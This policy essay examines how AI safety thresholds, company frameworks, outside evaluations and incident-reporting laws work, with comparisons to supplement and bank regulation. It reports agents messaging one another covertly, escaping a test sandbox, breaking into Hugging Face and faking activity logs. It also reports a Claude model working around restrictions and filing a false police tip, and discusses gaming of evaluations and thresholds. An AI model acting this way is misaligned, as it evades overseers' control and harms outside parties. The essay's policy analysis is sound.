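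A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the number of operations. It may not know what precision the customer used, how much of the time the chips were doing useful work, or whether the customer was training one model or running a hundred experiments. A regulator could use these records to catch a wildly false reported figure, but probably not to tell whether a model took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶. A developer might also deliberately keep a model just below a threshold, which could look much like ordinary efficiency to an outsider.

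Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its compute among uses. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. With that access, evaluators could check a training total against the original records and see what computing the total leaves out.

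Placing evaluators inside a few large companies would still not give state officials any figures from developers who stay below 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Officials learned from a voluntary announcement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 Claude models were below that threshold.

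## Who decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Each leading AI company decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but each developer chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results. Similarly, a food company decides whether its new ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). However, AI developers publish their rules, and some let outsiders examine the results.

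### How the company frameworks work

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers usually name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. They then test their models for those abilities. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

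| Framework | Dangerous abilities it tracks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (third version, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by misaligned models | Anthropic explains in regular risk reports how large it thinks the danger is and how it is controlling it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too |
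| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, evading human control | The company draws up a response plan and reviews the safety case before release |

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind gives its tests "alert thresholds" that are set below the dangerous level, so that it has time to prepare.

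A company can also change what a threshold requires. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of its competitors, if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The reason for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may just give the lead to a careless one. But they make the safeguards depend on competition as well as on danger.

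Developers also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update may fix a bad definition, or it may raise a threshold that a model is about to reach. Outsiders can at least compare the old and new wording. California requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework within 30 days and give their reasons, whereas a food company can revise its private case for an ingredient without telling anyone.

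### One decision, from test to safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

In one test, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also used Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Someone with a written plan would still be far from having a weapon, so this did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could not rule that out, as it had for earlier models, and it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for a firm answer.

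Anthropic added programs that screen conversations in real time and block help with these weapons. To make the model harder to steal, it also limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person's approval for some kinds of access. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

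These decisions weaken the comparison with supplements. When the evidence was unclear, both companies put their own products in the stricter category, whereas a supplement company would be unlikely to volunteer to have its capsules treated as drugs. But caution was less of a burden for the AI companies, since Anthropic still began selling Opus 4 the same day it announced its safeguards.

Caution still has drawbacks, because a filter that blocks help with a pathogen will sometimes block a biologist working on a vaccine. Amodei lists Anthropic's biological safeguards among measures that were commercially costly, and says the company adopted them after worrying results in tests of this kind.

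### A disputed threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply, since no single experiment shows when a model has crossed it. Developers watch for this ability because models that speed up research could produce stronger models faster than people can test them.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, reviewed the argument. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

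METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Private GRAS decisions could have the same weakness. An ingredient may well be safe even if the company's file doesn't show it, but nobody outside the company can read the file.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, though it is useful only if the company notices it.

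METR based this review on a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote separately about colleagues' findings, concluded that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had apparently been crossed.

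The wide range makes it difficult to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company set its threshold at the point where AI alone doubles the speed of progress. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 percent of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of only 1.6, and the model is below the threshold. If progress has tripled and AI accounts for the same share, the factor is 2.2, and the model is above it. Both cases fit METR's estimate. Under a company framework, the company decides what to do when the evidence fits both answers.

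### What outside evaluators can see

In its risk report, Anthropic also argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

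That reason for reassurance gets weaker with each more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

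The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR has worked with the company on several different terms in 2026:

| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it |
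| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included five tasks, with access to the model for 10 business days | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

METR was not paid for its two evaluations in September. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers who see that an independent group tested a model before release could easily assume that the group checked this. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own, but only to complement what Anthropic had told it.

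METR saw far more evidence for the November assessment, but the public did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern if the danger is that AI is already advancing too quickly. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

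Access has continued to grow. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

All this improves on GRAS, where Neltner and colleagues found no independently chosen panels. Anthropic chose to give METR access and could presumably end it. But METR has publicly criticized the company's evidence three times in a year, and the company kept giving it more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start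 a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

### What happens when the tests become too easy?

Developers often justify a release by showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. This requires a test that the model fails. If it passes every test, the results show only that its ability is at least as high as the hardest task requires.

METR faced this problem in June when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR also based this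 judgment on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. The judgment is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit than the model failing a test would be.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR usually gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task by how long it took a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

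At that rate, tests go out of date quickly. Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person two hours, and the longest task in the test takes 16. After three doublings, or one year, the models will be able to do that task too. The testers could add a month-long task, but they would have to estimate its difficulty or pay skilled people to spend a month on it.

But models fell short on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can use automatic checking in reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

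These results are reassuring about full automation of AI research, which takes judgment as well as programming. But open-ended tasks are a poor basis for a threshold, because people have to grade them and may disagree. If the company employs the graders, it can reach the answer it wants more easily than it could with an automatic score.

### Could pretraining loss serve as a shared limit?

One way around the problem is to measure something more basic than particular abilities. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he published OpenAI's own figures and called for common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone.

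Pretraining loss, which measures text prediction before reinforcement learning, works out like this for a text of N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39. If it gives one in two, the loss is about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 and 2 in these examples. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

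Pretraining loss covers a broad range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't reach a maximum score as a benchmark does. Developers can also measure it early, before the reinforcement learning that may make a model dangerous. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on code they had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. There is some doubt about the size of this change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may have come from the way OpenAI measured it.

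Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most obvious is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

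| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, which was much less capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

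Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. This need not harm the finished product, and customers don't care about pretraining loss. To get a lower score on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. A company can therefore avoid crossing a limit on loss without changing what it sells, as it can with a threshold based on the wording of a label.

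Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a limit on perplexity. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even if the model is otherwise brilliant. An auditor would catch that trick. But if a company trained a model to predict several tokens at once, or divided text into tokens differently, it could be unclear whether the company was cheating or just doing research.

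Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a limit on pretraining might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. In an automated audit, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan admits that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Models with stronger pretraining can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, though Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve too.

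The first objection is enough to rule out loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements and acknowledged that loss misses later training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would require more judgment because the measures will sometimes conflict.

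Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on loss would do some good, although companies would keep discovering better methods and could advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. They want a reasonable third party to apply the limit, and point out that Pachocki does not name one. If each company measures its own loss on its own text, it still decides when it has reached a shared limit. The companies' loss figures are also not comparable at present. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so GPT-4o's 0.904 and Claude Sonnet's 0.279 do not show that Anthropic was far ahead.

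### Self-assessment in the EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act lets companies decide for themselves whether some AI systems are high-risk. Separately from its rules on general-purpose models, the Act generally treats systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. A provider can conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only does a narrow clerical task. A program that sorts job applications into folders might qualify, but one that builds profiles of the applicants cannot.

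The exemption makes sense, since it would be wasteful to audit a filing tool as if it chose who got the job. But the provider benefits from describing its product as a filing tool. The Act therefore requires the provider to document its reasoning before selling the system, give the documents to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement to reduce paperwork, but member states' governments wanted to keep it.

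The history of GRAS supports keeping the registration requirement. Companies could still make self-serving decisions, but if 500 hiring tools were registered as harmless clerical aids, an official could pick 20 and ask for the documents. The FDA has never been able to do that with ingredients that companies certified privately, because it does not know what they are.

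## How do regulators learn of harm from a lightly regulated model?

Regulators rely mainly on developers to tell them when an AI system has caused harm, since a register shows only that the system exists. The main AI laws require developers to report an incident only if the model is powerful enough to be covered and the incident meets the law's threshold for seriousness.

### What developers must report

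California's SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals or alters a frontier model's weights, or gains unauthorized access to them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
3. A catastrophic risk comes true, for example in a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count during an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

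Only the fourth kind gives the state a warning before anyone is harmed. New York's law will work similarly from January 2027, but the EU's definition is broader.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds above | Largely the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
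| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
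| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Models below the threshold | Voluntary | No duty | No duty, unless the Commission designates the model |

In Illinois, reports go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

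Under the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, reports about models below the threshold are voluntary. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, so Anthropic would not have to tell the state if one of them injured somebody.

Developers' duty to report should arguably stay narrow, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. But a narrow duty works better if other people can report too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, made that argument and favored combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Sidley. But they can report only what they can see, and much of what goes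 wrong with an AI model happens on its developer's computers.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there is still little official evidence of how well its reporting system works. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law does not provide full transparency, in part because incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than the public. The state will begin producing yearly summaries, without identifying details, on January 1, 2027.

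The law has produced more documents from developers, including published safety frameworks and the regular summaries of internal risks described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But these summaries cover only what a company has assessed, so a danger it has overlooked won't appear in them.

At a hearing on August 10 about companies' compliance with the law, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Pho's article in Mission Local. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this problem. It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's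 suspicions.

In the best-known official action, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. In November the state's governor referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The public learned about several of them because companies chose to disclose them.

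In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A low count in the first state summary could therefore mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition leaves most of them out, or that companies aren't reporting them.

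### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

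In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The training compute of Haiku 4.5 is not public. Kaplan's disclosure covers models released in 2026, and Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025. But the total does not affect whether Anthropic had to report this incident, because a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident under California law.

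The police had the tip from the start, but probably had no reason to think an AI model had written it. Anthropic had the records that could show where the tip came from, but didn't notice for two months. The evidence about ephedra was similarly split between doctors, who saw some of the patients, and Metabolife, which held thousands of customer complaints. The important difference is that Anthropic published what it found, whereas Metabolife told the FDA it had received no serious complaints.

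The harm in this case was tiny, and designing a reporting law around one piece of spam would be a mistake. But a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and it would have been just as hard to trace.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave its fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but AI agents running on them found a way to leave messages for one another, got online and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

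| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | 0 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | 14 | An agent gets unintended internet access |
| June 27 | 46 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity |
| July 8 | 57 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and agents get online again |
| July 11 | 60 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
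| July 16 | 65 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| July 19 | 68 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | 70 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in. One of its teams noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led July's security response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert and decided the test did not need to stop. This supports the critics cited in Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), who blame many such incidents on the companies' poor security.

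The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, when OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report four weeks later.

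OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited them to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report therefore can't settle what the company knew in May or whether it should have acted.

### Did the compute threshold keep the hack out of the law?

The public evidence doesn't support treating California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the main reason the state's law failed to cover the hack, though Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the threshold. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give the training compute in its account, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

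State officials gave a different reason. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later explained that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. KQED likewise says the hack fell outside the law's definition of an incident, because nobody was hurt and the models were in a safety evaluation. On this view, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the hack even if the model had taken 10²⁷ operations to train.

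State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Both bills started at 10²⁶ operations, so if he is right, the difference lay in the duties each imposed above that threshold. If the research model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be a second reason why SB 53 did not apply, and McCandlish would be partly right.

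The state's reading of SB 53 is also open to challenge. The exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception, and only if the test was designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and the agents' first messages and first escape to the internet happened in training. METR and Redwood also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which a prosecutor could argue was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to prove than a break-in.

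The EU's code of practice has a clearer category for such cases and calls for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But it is unclear how far this duty reaches when the main model has never been on the market.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

If SB 53 had covered the hack, it would not have made the news public any sooner. OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face hack on July 20 and announced it the next day. Under the law's 15-day deadline, its confidential report to the state would have been due on August 4. The longer delay came earlier, between the first warnings inside OpenAI and the decision to stop the tests.

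A duty to report near misses might have done more. If the late-May discovery of forbidden internet access had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by about June 10, a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. Having to report it might also have made senior staff take the discovery seriously. But OpenAI says that models often look for shortcuts in their tests and that most of these are simple, such as finding the answers on a public website. A rule that covered every shortcut would produce many reports about cheating. A better trigger might be any unauthorized access to the internet or to another organization's systems, which is specific enough for an engineer to recognize.

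Supplement law has the same blind spot for milder complaints, which could show a pattern sooner.

AI compares well with supplements on speed so far. OpenAI began shutting down the tests 68 days after the first message, and the Philadelphia tip took about two months to come to light. Ephedra took almost ten years to remove, though OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement sold in Hawaii, took only about two months. The AI incidents left unusually clear evidence, because break-ins leave records on computers and one company could look up what its own agents had done. If a chatbot gradually made some lonely users more isolated, the evidence would be more like ephedra's, scattered harms with many other possible causes.

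Nobody can estimate what share of AI incidents goes unreported. For supplements, researchers could compare the FDA's reports with hospital and poison center records. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by July, which did not mean that other developers had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Companies that publish their failures can easily look worse than those that don't, which gives the others a reason to stay silent.

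### Can other laws fill the gap?

Defenders of light rules can reply that a model below the threshold is still subject to ordinary law. A company that lies about its product can face a fraud or consumer protection case, and a person injured by a defective product can sue, no matter how much compute was used to train the model. SB 53 adds no new liability for harm, according to a press release from Wiener's office, but existing liability still applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide.

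Companies below the threshold are still bound by general law, which has no numerical cutoff. It can also compensate victims, which an incident report can't do. The prospect of a large damages award may make a company more careful than a $1 million penalty would.

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has suffered harm and worked out who caused it. The Philadelphia police could not have complained to Anthropic in July about a tip because they had no reason to connect the tip with the company. Lawsuits can also keep evidence away from regulators, as with the confidentiality order that Metabolife cited. Metabolife's president was punished under ordinary law, but only four years after the ephedra ban.

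Criminal law is hard to apply to an AI agent that acts on its own. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack on purpose, it would probably be a crime under the main US computer hacking law. But that law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions. A civil negligence claim seems more suitable, because the question would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care after its early warnings.

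### Which models can a developer withdraw?

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it quickly stopped the tests, locked away the research model's weights and delayed other training. A developer that serves a model online can also withdraw it from customers, as Anthropic did when it shut down Fable and Mythos for weeks, whereas a supplement company cannot remove bottles from people's homes.

The FDA can order a supplement recall, but SB 53 doesn't let officials order a developer to withdraw a model, even if they can prove it is dangerous. The law lets them seek penalties only if a large developer has broken one of its duties, such as publishing a framework and following it.

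California's November recommendations would change this by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and requiring companies to have verified plans for carrying one out. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls the proposal a "kill switch". Much would depend on how much evidence the state needed. If it had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, it could face the same difficulty the FDA had with ephedra, but officials who could act on suspicion might cut off a service that hospitals and businesses relied on because of a false alarm.

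A shutdown order would do little to stop a model whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers can't recall such models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. A website can stop offering the file, but every existing copy will keep working. Pieter Cohen's team found recalled supplements still on sale, but customers eventually use up the bottles.

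Released weights also make harm harder to discover. Anthropic could trace the Philadelphia tip because it had run the model itself. If someone had downloaded a similar model and run it at home, the developer would have had no record of the tip, and a 15-day deadline that starts when the developer discovers the harm might never have begun.

Small companies can use open models cheaply, and outside researchers can examine them closely. After an incident involving an open model, the most useful response is often to protect the targets. OpenAI told the maker of its package-management software about one of the flaws that the agents had exploited, so that other customers could be protected. Such a warning helps defend against later attacks, whichever model carries them out. These warnings may soon matter more, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar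 hacking ability.

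## Which rules keep a lighter tier from being exploited or going out of date?

Australia also has a lighter tier for vitamins and herbal products, with more safeguards than the American one. The medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), calls these products listed medicines. As in the United States, a company certifies that its own product meets the rules and can sell it without an official check. But the company can use only ingredients that the TGA has assessed as low-risk, and it must pick its health claims from an approved list. Every listed medicine appears in a public register and carries a number on its label.

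The approved list spares the regulator from acting against each new stimulant separately, as the FDA had to do with DMAA and its replacements. An Australian company can't lawfully put a substance in a listed medicine until the TGA has added it to the list. But the list may keep out harmless products. According to the TGA's *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026), the agency approved 15 of the 19 ingredient applications it completed in the two years to June 2025, but none of the eight applications for new health claims. A list also does little to stop companies from secretly adding drugs to their capsules.

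### What Australia's reviews found

After a product is listed, the TGA can make the company produce its evidence, and can check whether the labeling and advertising follow the rules.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that reached a finding | 96 | 123 |
| Products that broke the rules | 69 (72%) | 71 (58%) |
| Of these, withdrawn by the company | 27 | 32 |
| Removed from the register by the TGA | 9 | 4 |
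| Corrected and still on the register | 33 | 35 |

These failure rates are high, but they don't apply to listed medicines in general, because the TGA chose products using complaints, referrals and its own data. The fall from 72 to 58 percent could mean companies were complying more, or that the agency chose different products to review. The breaches also vary in seriousness. One entry in the TGA's *Listed medicine compliance reports*, a public database of results, concerns nine batches whose labels lacked a required warning.

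Companies seem to respond when the TGA contacts them, probably because they need to stay on the register to keep selling. But even counting educational emails, the agency raised compliance questions about only 4 percent of listings in 2024–25. That implies about 17,000 listings in all, so the 131 reviews it completed that year (eight reached no finding) covered less than 1 percent. Because Australia has a register, the TGA could easily add 100 randomly chosen products to its yearly reviews to find out how common breaches are.

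In 2018 Australia added a middle tier, called assessed listed medicines, for products with somewhat riskier health claims. The TGA evaluates the evidence that these products work before it lists them. Companies have barely used this tier. The TGA approved one new product in each of two years, while almost 4,000 ordinary listed medicines joined the register. A likely reason is that a company can choose a milder claim and skip an evaluation that may take 150 working days. A voluntary middle tier needs to offer companies something they can't get more easily in the tier below.

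### What happened when Congress raised a threshold for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) explains. In 2018 it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion, partly because the old one covered many ordinary regional banks. For banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, it left much of the decision about stricter supervision to the Federal Reserve.

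The Fed used this discretion to exempt the lowest category of large banks from some rules and to relax others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* says some of the changes went further than the 2018 law required. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023.

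In its review, the Fed found that the changes had lowered the bank's requirements for capital (its cushion against losses) and liquidity (cash and assets it could sell quickly). It concluded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The Fed also blamed the bank's board and the Fed's own supervisors. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said stronger standards should apply to more firms (Sagalow, 2023).

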